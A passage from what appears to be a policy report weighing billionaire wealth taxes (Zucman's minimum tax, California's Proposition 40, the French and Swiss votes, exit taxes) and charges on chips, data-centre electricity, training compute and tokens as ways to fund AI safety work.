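The valuation date matters most if prices collapse before the tax is paid. A founder worth $10 billion on 31 December would owe $200 million. If her shares fell by 60 percent before she paid, the bill would be 5 percent of her remaining wealth. The government could reduce this risk by using average prices over several years or by allowing payment in instalments, which Biden's proposal would have spread over five years.

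Revenue from the minimum tax would also fall faster than wealth if billionaires' other taxes held steady. Zucman calculates that billionaires would owe a minimum of about $284 billion, of which they already pay around $43 billion. If their wealth halved and they still paid $43 billion, the top-up would drop from about $242 billion to $99 billion, a fall of nearly 60 percent. But they would probably sell fewer shares at a profit and pay less income tax, so the top-up would fall less but the government's other revenue would shrink.

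Rising asset prices increase the revenue a wealth tax would raise. Emmanuel Saez and Zucman estimated in 2021 that Senator Warren's proposed wealth tax would raise $3 trillion over ten years. For her nearly identical 2026 bill, they estimated $6.2 trillion, as The American Prospect (2026) reported.

If a safety institute received half a percent of the revenue, its income would rise and fall with all of these swings. A crash in AI shares would cut it sharply, because so many of the largest fortunes now depend on AI. A law that paid the institute a fixed sum before anything else would protect it much better, since even $99 billion in revenue would be far more than enough to cover a payment of $1 billion.

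### The economists' dispute

Economists disagree about the tax. Common Dreams reported that seven Nobel laureates endorsed it in *Le Monde* because, they argued, it works against every kind of tax avoidance at once. In *Failures of Wealth Taxation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Edwards (2026) objects that wealth taxes raise little money, add complexity, drive capital abroad and slow growth.

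Some opponents call any wealth tax double taxation, since people have already paid tax on the money they saved. Zucman replies that his tax is only a minimum, so anyone who has paid enough income tax owes nothing more. That is a good answer for a single year, but it doesn't settle what happens over several. Suppose a founder pays $200 million a year for ten years on a $10 billion stake that originally cost her nothing, then sells it and pays 20 percent capital gains tax, another $2 billion. She owes no top-up in the year of the sale, but the formula gives her no credit for the $2 billion she had already paid on the same gain. Colombia partly dealt with this by letting people deduct their excess presumed income from later taxable income, and a new law could do something similar.

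Timbeau mainly objects that wealth is a poor guide to income. If one person earns 12 percent on $10 billion and another earns 1 percent, both owe at least $200 million, which is a sixth of the first person's income and twice the second's. Zucman would presumably reply that billionaires rarely earn so little for long, and he expects most of them to be able to pay from their returns. But this again depends on an average, so the tax could still treat a few billionaires badly.

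Timbeau would tax capital gains when owners sell their assets, give them away or leave them to their heirs. This avoids having to estimate what a company is worth and avoids taxing gains that later vanish, but a founder can postpone the tax for decades. Inheritance tax also comes late. Zucman notes that only about one in a hundred very rich people dies each year, so a strict 40 percent tax on their estates is equivalent to a yearly tax of 0.4 percent of wealth. Still, his assumptions imply that it would raise nearly $40 billion a year from the world's billionaires, after allowing for some avoidance and the inheritance taxes they already pay. Even this much weaker tax could pay for AI safety several times over, although the money would arrive irregularly in any one country.

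The effect on investment is harder to judge. Zucman calculates that the tax would reduce billionaires' average return, after tax and inflation, from 7.2 percent a year to 5.5 percent. A fortune that would have doubled in ten years would instead grow by about 70 percent. He thinks this change is too small to discourage many people, because 5.5 percent is about what the average owner of wealth earns after tax.

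It is also unclear how much investment the tax would displace. When a founder sells shares to pay it, the company keeps its chips and staff, but the buyer might otherwise have put the money into another business, and the government may spend it on pensions instead. The world invests about a quarter of its output, or $27 trillion a year, so even if all $242 billion came out of investment, the loss would be less than 1 percent. That loss would fall disproportionately on young technology companies, where founders own large stakes and often invest their gains in other new companies. A founder who began with 20 percent of a company and gave up 2 percent of her shares every year would have about 16 percent of the company left after ten years, and might lose control of it. People who want AI development to slow down may welcome some of these effects, but a tax on all billionaires is a very indirect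 way to slow it.

Critics also say that Zucman and his colleagues overstate the revenue. Common Dreams' *Tax the Rich Across the Land!* reports that Senator Sanders's proposed 5 percent tax on American billionaires would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years according to its supporters, but $3.3 trillion according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that expects more avoidance. The gap is proportionally wider for California's proposed one-off tax. Boll and colleagues expect it to raise about $100 billion, but another study estimates around $30 billion once the rich start leaving (Bentata and Delsol, 2026, *La Californie essaye de mettre en oeuvre sa version de la taxe*). Zucman points out that his low estimate for the global tax assumes 20 percent evasion, while economists usually assume 15 percent. He also argues, in *Why ‘We Need To Tax Billionaires’*, that if every French billionaire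 left tomorrow, France would lose only about 0.03 percent of its tax revenue.

Zucman's estimate covers only the first year. After that, the tax would leave existing fortunes smaller than they would have been without it, so revenue would grow more slowly unless new billionaires made up the difference. He also leaves out the possibility that billionaires would give more away to reduce their tax. That incentive looks weak, because giving away $100 million would save only $2 million a year. But AI safety research depends partly on rich donors, and some of them might give less if they had to pay the tax, perhaps because they felt they had already done their share.

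These disagreements matter a great deal for national budgets, since a government that expected $100 billion and received $30 billion would have to cut spending or borrow. They hardly matter for funding AI safety, because even if Zucman's lower estimate were ten times too high, the tax would still raise about $20 billion a year, twice the largest of the reference sums.

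## What happens when governments try to tax large fortunes?

Zucman's revenue estimates assume that the tax passes and that most billionaires stay to pay it. In 2025 and 2026, voters or legislators rejected taxes on large fortunes in California, France and Switzerland, and several of California's richest people left before the vote.

### California's billionaire tax

In October 2025 the union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of California's billionaires. It went to the voters in November 2026 as Proposition 40. Anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 would have owed the tax in 2027, with the option of paying more to spread it over five years. The California Secretary of State's voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, explains that real estate, pensions and retirement accounts generally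 didn't count. Ninety percent of the money had to go to health care, where federal cuts had reduced funding, and the rest to education, food assistance and running the tax.

The residence date fell ten months before the vote, so billionaires couldn't avoid the tax by leaving during the campaign. But they had about two months after the announcement to leave before that date. City Journal names six people who publicly left in time, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the investor Peter Thiel and the film director Steven Spielberg. Together they were worth an estimated $536 billion, about a quarter of the wealth the drafters had hoped to tax.

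The supporters' estimate of $100 billion came from *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*, by Galle, Gamage and colleagues. They took 5 percent of about $2.2 trillion, or $110 billion, and assumed that avoidance would reduce this by a tenth. The economist Joshua Rauh and colleagues at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, first estimated revenue of about $40 billion. CBS News reported that they later cut this to about $30 billion.

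The six departures explain less than half of the gap, since 5 percent of $536 billion is $27 billion. Most of the rest depends on predictions about other people leaving quietly, and on the chance that judges would exempt some of those who had left. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* also expected a court challenge to the residence date. Boll and colleagues, who also expected about $100 billion, counted Page and Brin as residents who were only considering a move, so their figure looks too high unless the state could have proved that the two men hadn't really left. The state's own analysts gave no estimate more precise than "tens of billions of dollars".

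The tax might also have cost the state money in later years, because billionaires who leave stop paying its income tax. If a state loses L dollars a year for ever and discounts future money at a rate r, the loss is worth

L / r

today. At 3 percent, losing $1 billion a year is as bad as losing $33 billion now, which is more than Rauh's team expected the tax to raise. Losing $300 million a year is equivalent to $10 billion. The state's analysts thought the loss would probably be below $1 billion a year, which leaves room for either answer. Rauh's team thought California would end up poorer in most scenarios.

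A departing billionaire's income tax can be small, however. Boll and colleagues estimate that California's billionaires together pay $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, or 2.4 percent of the total. Page and Brin paid none on their shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, so California lost much less income tax when they left than one would expect from their fortunes. But the state collected no wealth tax to offset that loss, and a government risks the same outcome just by proposing a wealth tax.

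### The campaign and the vote

Opponents formed a committee called Building a Better California, which raised more than $333 million. Counting other donations, ultra-wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million, while the campaign for the tax raised $33.5 million, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *California Voters Reject Prop. 40 Billionaire Tax* (2026). Brin alone gave more than $130 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026), but 5 percent of his fortune, which Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* put at about $260 billion, would have been about $13 billion.

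A tax meant only for AI safety could be far smaller than 5 percent. California's billionaires had $2.3 trillion in July 2026, so a yearly tax of 0.043 percent would raise $1 billion if none of them left the state. Brin's share would be about $113 million, less than he spent on the campaign. But he would have to pay it every year, and billionaires may oppose a tiny wealth tax almost as fiercely as a large one because a later government could raise the rate.

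Counting took weeks because California accepts postal ballots that arrive up to a week after election day, and the margin of defeat shrank during the count. An early report had the tax losing by 54 percent to 46. On 9 November, the count was 5,789,026 votes against and 5,159,356 in favour, or 52.9 percent to 47.1, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Truthout's *Taxing the Wealthy in California Got Harder* gives later figures of about 52 percent to 48. The state must post certified results by 11 December, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026).

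Money was probably not the only reason the tax failed. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's main teachers' union and Planned Parenthood opposed it, though all three are usually on the left in such debates. Newsom said that he would rather tax billionaires at the federal level. In June, the union behind the tax offered to lower the rate to 2 percent, but couldn't reach a deal with him. Not all billionaires objected to the tax. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told CBS News that he was fine with paying.

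Opponents had also put two rival measures on the ballot. Proposition 41, on audits of new special taxes, failed. Proposition 42 passed by 51.3 percent to 48.7, according to CBS News' count. It bars California from creating new taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, and from taxing people retroactively. State legislators can't override the ban, but voters can undo it with another ballot measure, according to an Associated Press report on WFTV.

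Chris Hoene of the California Budget & Policy Center told Truthout that this changes less than it seems, because supporters of a wealth tax would have needed a ballot measure anyway. He may be right about the politics, but a new measure would also have to lift the ban on retroactive taxes. Otherwise, billionaires could avoid the tax by moving away before the vote. For now, California, where many of the largest AI fortunes are, can't put even a 0.043 percent tax on them for any purpose without another statewide vote. The health-care union says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to fund health care.

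On the same day, voters were much more supportive of taxes on high incomes. Washington voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for higher incomes, including 8.4 percent on income above $1 million. California voters made permanent an extra income tax of 1 to 3 percent on high earners, mostly to fund public schools. The Los Angeles Times found that unions spent about $88 million supporting the California measure because advertisements against the billionaire tax were reducing support for both measures.

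An income tax avoids having to value private companies, but it misses most of the wealth of founders who don't sell shares. In CalMatters' *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), the strategist Brandon Castillo offered another explanation, that voters will pay for a good cause if they believe the money will reach it. That is easier to believe about schools and fire engines than about research on how to test an AI model. But Proposition 40 lost even though it promised nearly all its revenue to hospitals and clinics.

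### The votes in France and Switzerland

France came closer than anywhere else to adopting Zucman's design. A bill from Green deputies would have made everyone with more than €100 million, about 1,800 households, pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. The National Assembly passed it in February 2025 by 116 votes to 39, with most deputies absent or abstaining, and the Senate rejected it in June. Left-wing parties then proposed the tax as an amendment to the 2026 budget, and the Assembly voted it down on 31 October 2025 by 228 to 172. The budget France adopted in February 2026 left out the minimum tax and instead taxed certain luxury assets that rich people keep in holding companies.

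Much of the French argument was about company founders. Arthur Mensch, who runs the AI company Mistral, said he didn't have the cash to pay the tax, and Zucman answered that founders could pay in shares. The Socialists proposed a version that exempted family firms and innovative companies, but deputies rejected that too. Such an exemption would avoid many of the tax's practical difficulties, but it would also exclude most AI fortunes.

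The vote most similar to one on taxing large fortunes to pay for AI safety took place in Switzerland. The youth wing of the Social Democratic Party proposed a 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, with all proceeds reserved for addressing climate change. On 30 November 2025, about 78 percent of voters rejected it, including a majority in every canton.

Climate change, like a catastrophe caused by AI, is a global risk, and most of the benefit of Swiss spending on it would go to foreigners. The climate earmark wasn't enough to get an unpopular tax passed. Beyond that, the vote is weak evidence about earmarking for such a risk, because a voter who cared a great deal about the climate could reasonably have opposed this tax. The rate was extreme, and owners of family companies said their heirs would have to sell the businesses. In an expert report for the federal tax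 authority, the economist Marius Brülhart estimated that more than three quarters of the taxable fortunes would leave the country or otherwise escape the tax.

### How many rich people leave?

Brian Galle, who helped draft California's tax, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *California billionaires’ revolt over a wealth tax is ‘nonsense,’ architect says*, that Switzerland and Spain show wealth taxes can last. Both countries still collect them, but economists' research on how taxpayers there respond is less encouraging than Galle implies.

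The most reassuring evidence comes from Scandinavia. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) used tax and population registers from Denmark and Sweden, which abolished their wealth taxes in 1997 and 2007. It compared people rich enough to pay the tax with slightly poorer people who weren't, before and after the reforms. It concluded that raising the top rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. When a business owner left the country, employment at the firm fell by about a third, but so few owners left that the effect on the whole economy was tiny.

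The study's evidence comes from countries that cut the tax, and people may react differently when a government introduces one. The Swedish tax also exempted many controlling owners of listed companies, so the founders with the largest fortunes had less reason to leave. Most people in the study were rich but had far less than a billion dollars.

Moving within a country is easier than moving abroad, because people keep their language, passport and perhaps even their office. Spain brought back its wealth tax in 2011 and let its regions set the rates, and Madrid chose zero. *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano, 2025) compared Madrid with the other regions before and after the change. Within five years, the number of wealthy people in Madrid had grown by about 10 percent relative to the other regions. Smaller differences in rates between those regions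 had little effect, so people seem to have been attracted by the zero rate in particular. Many of them may have changed their official address without really moving, for example by registering at a second home.

Many rich people left Norway when it raised taxes in 2022, but their departures don't give a usable estimate of how many people a given tax rate drives out. Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1 percent that year and also increased the tax on dividends. The newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* counted more than 30 very rich people who left in 2022, more than in the previous 13 years combined. Many went to Switzerland, including the industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke, one of Norway's richest men. The count has no comparison group and can't separate the effect of the wealth tax from that of the dividend tax. Rich Norwegians also had reason to fear that the government would make leaving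 more expensive, which it did in November 2022, so some may have brought forward moves they would have made later anyway.

Averages are also a poor guide to billionaires because a few people own so much of the wealth. The six who left California were about 2 or 3 percent of the state's billionaires, about as many as one might expect from the Scandinavian study, but they took a quarter of the wealth. If six others had left, the state might have lost almost nothing. Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California Prop. 40 fails*, and he made a deal with the company to help him pay without giving up his ownership stake.

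### Wealth that stays but disappears from tax returns

*Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) found a much bigger response in Switzerland, where cantons and municipalities set their own rates. When a place cut its rate by one percentage point, the wealth its residents reported rose by at least 43 percent within six years. To find out why, the researchers followed individual taxpayers in Lucerne and Bern, two cantons that changed their rates by different amounts. People moving in explained about a quarter of the increase, and rising house prices about a fifth. Extra saving could explain only a little of the rest, so most of it was probably wealth that people had previously left off their tax returns.

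If reported wealth responds to tax rises as it does to tax cuts, raising the rate by two percentage points would shrink it to 1 / 1.43² of its original level, or about half. That loss is far larger than the one-fifth Zucman allows for. It would reduce the $60 billion a year that Europe might collect from its billionaires to $30 billion, still three times the largest reference sum.

The Swiss figure doesn't apply to every country, because Swiss banks don't report their Swiss customers' accounts to the tax office, which makes hiding money unusually easy there. A founder can't hide a large stake in a listed American company, because the law makes her disclose it, and Boll and colleagues find that such stakes make up about two thirds of California billionaires' wealth. Hiding money abroad has also become harder since 2017, when governments began automatically sharing information about foreigners'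 bank accounts. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part, but the United States is not a full participant, and the system doesn't cover paintings or most property.

Rich people can also reduce their taxable wealth legally. Durán-Cabré, Esteller-Moré and Mas-Montserrat (2019) followed taxpayers in Catalonia after Spain reintroduced its wealth tax. For each 0.1 percentage point increase in a taxpayer's average rate, taxable wealth fell by about 3.2 percent over four years. This was partly because people rearranged their holdings to qualify for an exemption for family businesses, which they could do without leaving Catalonia.

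Bank reporting and fewer exemptions deal with hidden or rearranged wealth, but neither affects a founder who openly moves to Dubai, so that case needs a different remedy.

### Taxing people who leave

Governments most often respond to departures with an exit tax, which treats people as though they had sold their shares on the day they left. Suppose a founder has $10 billion of shares that cost her nothing, and her country taxes capital gains at 30 percent. She would owe $3 billion on leaving, which gives her a strong reason to stay. A 2 percent wealth tax would take 15 years to collect that much if her fortune stayed the same. But someone who bought $10 billion of shares last week would have no gain to tax and would owe nothing on leaving.

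Many countries already have exit taxes, which apply to unrealised gains when people move abroad. Germany has taxed departing owners of company shares since 1972, and France has had its present exit tax since 2011. How well these taxes work depends on their detailed rules. Norwegians used to owe nothing if they kept their shares for five years after leaving. The government abolished this exemption in 2022, and since 2024 people who leave have had to pay within 12 years, whether or not they sell. In France the tax still lapses after two years, or five for larger holdings. EU free-movement rules also limit what member states can demand from people who move within the EU, and in 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled against an earlier French exit tax for this reason.

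The United States is in the strongest position to tax large fortunes because it taxes its citizens wherever they live. A Californian can escape a state tax by moving to Nevada, but an American has to give up her citizenship to escape a federal wealth tax. Wealthy people who do that already face an exit tax on their gains, and Senator Warren's 2021 wealth-tax bill would also have taken 40 percent of their wealth above $50 million. So departures from California are weak evidence of how many people a federal tax would drive away.

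A government can also keep taxing people for some years after they leave. The French bill would have done so for five years. A 2020 California bill would have phased the tax out over ten years, but it never became law, and it would probably have faced a challenge under the US Constitution, which protects the right to move between states. Similar rules exist for other taxes. Sweden can tax former residents' gains on shares for ten years, and the Netherlands treats its citizens as residents for inheritance tax for ten years after they leave. Spain goes furthest, treating citizens who move to a listed tax haven as residents for the year of the move and the next four, though its list doesn't include Switzerland.

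Such rules often conflict with tax treaties. Many treaties allow only the country where a person now lives to tax her shares, so her former country would have to renegotiate before taxing them. It may also struggle to collect the tax if she has left no assets there to seize.

The most ambitious response is for other countries to collect the tax that a haven doesn't, much as a backstop rule already does for company profits. Suppose a billionaire in a haven owes $200 million under the international standard and pays nothing. If 40 percent of her company's sales are in countries that apply the standard, those countries could together collect $80 million, perhaps by making the company withhold it from her dividends or hand over some of her shares. She would gain much less by moving. No group of countries has tried this for personal wealth. The company might argue in court that it shouldn't have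 to pay a shareholder's tax, and a country whose only connection with her is her company's sales there would have a weak claim to her fortune.

Something similar has worked inside Spain. In 2022 the national government created a "solidarity tax" on fortunes above €3 million and let people subtract whatever wealth tax they had paid to their region. Residents of Madrid had paid none, so they owed the full amount. The tax raised €623 million in its first year, nearly nine tenths of it from Madrid. The regional government, which had refused for a decade to tax wealth, then changed its rules so that it would receive the money, because its rich residents would pay either way and it had nothing left to gain from a zero rate. But Spain's national government can tax Madrid's residents directly, while no international body can tax residents of Switzerland or Dubai.

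## How would a charge on compute work?

Computing is easier to tax than a founder's wealth, because most of it is recorded on an invoice or a meter, while a tax office has to estimate what her shares are worth. Nvidia designs an AI chip and a contractor in Taiwan makes it. A data-centre operator buys the chip, installs it and pays for its electricity. An AI developer rents it to train a model, rents more chips to run the model, and sells the output by the token. Governments could tax the sale of the chip, the electricity, the calculations the chip performs, the rent or the tokens.

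*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they lose money. Any of these taxes would still apply to the computing they use. Ramzanali also lists taxes on things other than computing, such as layoffs and robotaxis.

### Chips

A chip tax would have few taxpayers because the chip industry is so concentrated. The seller or importer would pay a percentage of the price shown on the invoice or customs declaration. If states set up a chip registry to verify an AI agreement, the tax office could check sales against the registry.

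Some companies would have no sale price to report. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and uses many of them itself, so the tax office would have to estimate a price. A manufacturer could reduce its tax by selling its chips cheaply and charging more for the software and cabling that come with them. If the law taxed only chips above a certain performance, manufacturers would design chips that fell just below it, as Nvidia did for its Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports in 2022.

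Ordinary sales taxes can already cover chips, but some governments exempt them. Virginia has more large data centres than any other American state, and it exempts their equipment from its 5.3 percent sales tax (Heckt, *JLARC*). *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that operators bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software in the 2025 financial year. The full tax on that would have been about $1.8 billion. The state's analysts assume that about half of the industry's activity in Virginia depends on the exemption, so ending it might bring in closer to $900 million, nearly enough to fund a $1 billion safety budget.

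The US government has also tried to take a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips in return for export licences. In December President Trump offered to allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25 percent share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

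At that rate, $4 billion of sales would raise $1 billion for the general budget. But the levy probably raises little, because Nvidia's sales forecast in August 2026 assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). A safety institute that relied on the levy would lose its income whenever either government blocked the sales.

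### Electricity

Electricity is the simplest part of computing to tax because utilities already meter it. Since 1 July 2026, Virginia has taxed data-centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The utility adds the tax to the operator's bill and sends the money to the state's utility regulator.

Operators that generate their own power have no utility bill, so they must report their use to the state's environment department every quarter. The department then checks the figures with the commission, according to the Virginia General Assembly's budget text. The commission must also collect data on data centres' electricity contracts each year, as National Law Review's *2026 Virginia Environmental Legislative Update for Data Centers* describes. Officials could compare this data with the tax payments.

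Virginia had collected only $25 million from the tax by mid-October. WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026) reported that some utilities with older payment systems hadn't yet sent all they owed. Officials expected the total for the two months those payments covered to reach at least $90 million. *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026) reported that the state had collected $91.4 million by the end of October, against a projection of $600 million by the following June. If the $91.4 million covers two months of electricity, a full year would bring in about $550 million.

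The law caps collections at $600 million a year, or about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Growth in electricity use beyond that will add no revenue, so the tax can't keep pace with AI for long. The tax also expires on 30 June 2028, although a legislative subcommittee has until 15 December 2026 to recommend ways of raising more from the industry.

An estimate made before the tax began would have predicted much less revenue. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia's data centers use* (2026) reported that Harvard researchers used satellite images and industry data to find the largest American data centres, and calculated that the 142 in Virginia used 21.4 billion kilowatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax on that would be $235 million. The study left out smaller sites, and the industry has grown since, but the gap is still wide. One benefit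 of taxing electricity is that someone has to record how much data centres use.

The same uncertainty affects H.R. 10102, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at every American data centre with a capacity above 1 megawatt. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the tax would cover power from both the grid and on-site generators, and her office expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year based on current use. At that rate, the taxed sites would be using 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The largest sites use about 86 billion, based on the Harvard figures, so a tax on those alone might raise about half as much.

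Companies would find it hard to hide a large data centre from an electricity tax, but they could argue about what kind of site it is. Virginia exempts facilities whose main function is to provide internet access or communications, as Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* explains. The owner of a site that does both exempt and taxable work therefore has a reason to describe it as mainly a communications centre. An operator with its own gas turbines might also under-report its electricity use, although its fuel purchases would probably reveal this.

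The bigger problem is that an electricity meter doesn't show what the power is used for, so training a model, streaming a film and processing bank payments are all taxed at the same rate per kilowatt-hour. New chips also do more work with the same electricity, so the tax on each operation falls over time. The tax is already small compared with the cost of computing. An AI chip and its share of the cooling use roughly 1.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per hour, so Virginia's tax adds about 1.5 cents to an hour of chip time that might rent for $2.50.

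### Operations used in training

A charge on training would apply most directly to the activity that people worried about powerful AI want to control. Developers would pay according to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, they use to train a model. The EU already uses this measure to decide which models face stricter rules, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Operations have no meter, so the developer would have to calculate them. For the most common type of language model, a good approximation is

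operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could check this figure against the capacity of the developer's chips.

The total amount of compute taxed depends on what the law counts. An operation on 4-bit numbers takes much less work than one on 16-bit numbers, but a simple count treats them as equal. If a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, the law has to specify whether the operations that produced those answers count too. A developer could also lower its total by splitting the work between several companies or doing part of it abroad. A tax only on training would also miss the extra computing that some models do when they answer a question, which gives them much of their ability.

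The tax base would also be narrow. The 100-day training run in the verification example would cost $600 million. If developers worldwide did ten such runs a year, they would spend $6 billion on computing, and raising $1 billion would require a tax of about 17 percent. At that rate, a year with only five runs would raise half as much. This seems a poor way to pay inspectors, because their work would continue between runs.

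### Rented computing and AI revenue

Cloud companies bill their customers for chip time, so a tax on those bills could use existing accounts. But it would miss any computing that an AI company did in its own data centre without billing itself.

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) gives the most careful answer to this problem. Senator Ron Wyden's staff propose a "low single-digit" tax on the receipts of American data-centre operators. For the largest companies, the tax office would also calculate the minimum a data centre should have earned by adding together part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit margin. The company would pay tax on its actual receipts or this minimum, whichever was higher.

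Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion and the tax office counts a fifth of that each year. With $500 million in running costs and a 20 percent margin, the minimum is

($2 billion + $0.5 billion) × 1.2 = $3 billion

A 2 percent tax on that $3 billion would raise $60 million. If the owner kept most of the site for its own use and reported only $1 billion in sales to outsiders, a tax on actual receipts would raise $20 million.

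The rule would cover operators with more than, for example, $25 billion in data-centre assets. It would also cover a site owned by someone else if more than half of its services went to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centres. Without that second condition, a large AI company could avoid the charge by having a smaller one own the building. The proposal would exempt the share of a site's assets dating from before 2024, except for the largest companies. It covers data centres in space but leaves open how to tax foreign data centres that serve Americans.

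The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation* proposes a 2.5 percent levy on the revenue of AI providers, data-centre operators and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies). The levy is modelled on those that Australian farmers pay towards agricultural research. The academy has separately asked for 200 million Australian dollars a year for national computing facilities. The levy could raise that amount from 8 billion dollars of revenue.

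A levy like this can tax the same computing several times. Suppose an AI provider earns $100 from a customer and pays $60 of it to a cloud company, which pays $30 to a data-centre operator. Their revenues add up to $190, so the levy takes $4.75. A company that does all three jobs itself has revenue of only $100 and pays $2.50. Unless the law lets each company subtract what it has paid to the others, the levy will favour the biggest firms.

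Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from using AI models, although he acknowledged that it was against his own interest. Such a tax would raise $1 billion from about $33 billion of taxable revenue. Amodei wanted to redistribute the money and didn't mention using it for safety research.

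### Tokens

A token tax applies when an AI company sells the use of its model. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to collect one. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 percent, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The tax goes to the country where the customer is, even if the data centre is elsewhere. Argentina could therefore collect tax on American models used there, which it couldn't do by taxing chips or electricity at home.

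Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, exempting a chatbot that one business sells to another, to avoid distorting AI development and discouraging investment in it. Tom Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Tax that his proposal for California would do the opposite, covering large-scale corporate use and exempting consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Combining the two exemptions would leave a token tax with hardly anything to tax.

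Steyer also proposes a tax of "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data, without saying what fraction. Even a small fraction of a cent could be a large tax. If a million tokens sell for $10, each token costs a thousandth of a cent, so a tax of a hundredth of a cent per token would be ten times the price.

The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks tokens are too hard to identify to tax. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and the same sentence can need more tokens in one model or language than in another. Under a flat charge per token, a company could cut its tax by dividing text into longer pieces. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem because the customer's bill is the same however the company divides the text.

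Irwin and colleagues worry that an AI company could charge its customers for all their tokens but report fewer to the tax office. It could recount the text in a way that produces a lower number, secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, or leave out the hidden tokens that many models generate while working towards an answer. Their solution is to make the cloud company that runs the model keep records and check the tax in up to three stages:

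1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own usage logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges tax on the average number of tokens for that kind of model. Norway does something similar with oil, taxing it at an official price instead of the price companies report.
3. If the average doesn't settle the matter either, outside auditors get full access to the model and count the tokens directly.

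For example, if the average is 800 tokens per request and a company reports 500 million tokens for a million requests, it would pay tax on 800 million. But Irwin and colleagues concede that the checks in the first two stages don't yet work reliably. A government that adopted the system now would need full access from the start, and AI companies would resist giving it.

Much of this machinery also looks unnecessary for the tax in their own example. That tax is 10 percent of the bill, so the tax office needs only the bill, and a company that understates it is committing ordinary accounting fraud. Token counts matter if the charge is a flat amount per token or if the company gives its product away. They could also help determine how much of the price is for AI when a company sells it as part of an office software package.

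The cloud records also have a weakness, because several cloud companies develop AI or own stakes in companies that do. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a combined company, but its records would not be an independent check. Companies could also avoid the system by downloading a free model and running it on their own chips. To catch this kind of avoidance, the government would need a chip registry or some way of monitoring the hardware, which are some of the same tools needed to verify an AI agreement.

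Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations, partly because developers keep making models more efficient. If a developer halves the operations needed to generate 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations falls by half, while a fixed tax on each token stays the same. However, their proposed tax is a percentage of the price, so its revenue would also fall if competition led developers to pass the saving on to customers.

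### A tax that rises with unemployment

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) would charge a large AI company 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2026. Casar argued in The American Prospect that companies already track tokens to bill their largest customers.

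Because the rate on tokens is lower, a company that charges normal prices would pay the revenue tax. The token tax would apply when a company gives a lot away. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the token tax counts the value of all the tokens a company processes. A company that sells $4 billion of AI services and gives away another $6 billion worth would owe 3 percent of $4 billion, or $120 million, under the revenue tax and 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million, under the token tax. It would pay the larger amount.

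These rates apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 percent, and they rise as unemployment rises. That makes sense for a jobs programme, which needs more money when more people are out of work. But a safety institute may need the most money when models are improving quickly, regardless of unemployment.

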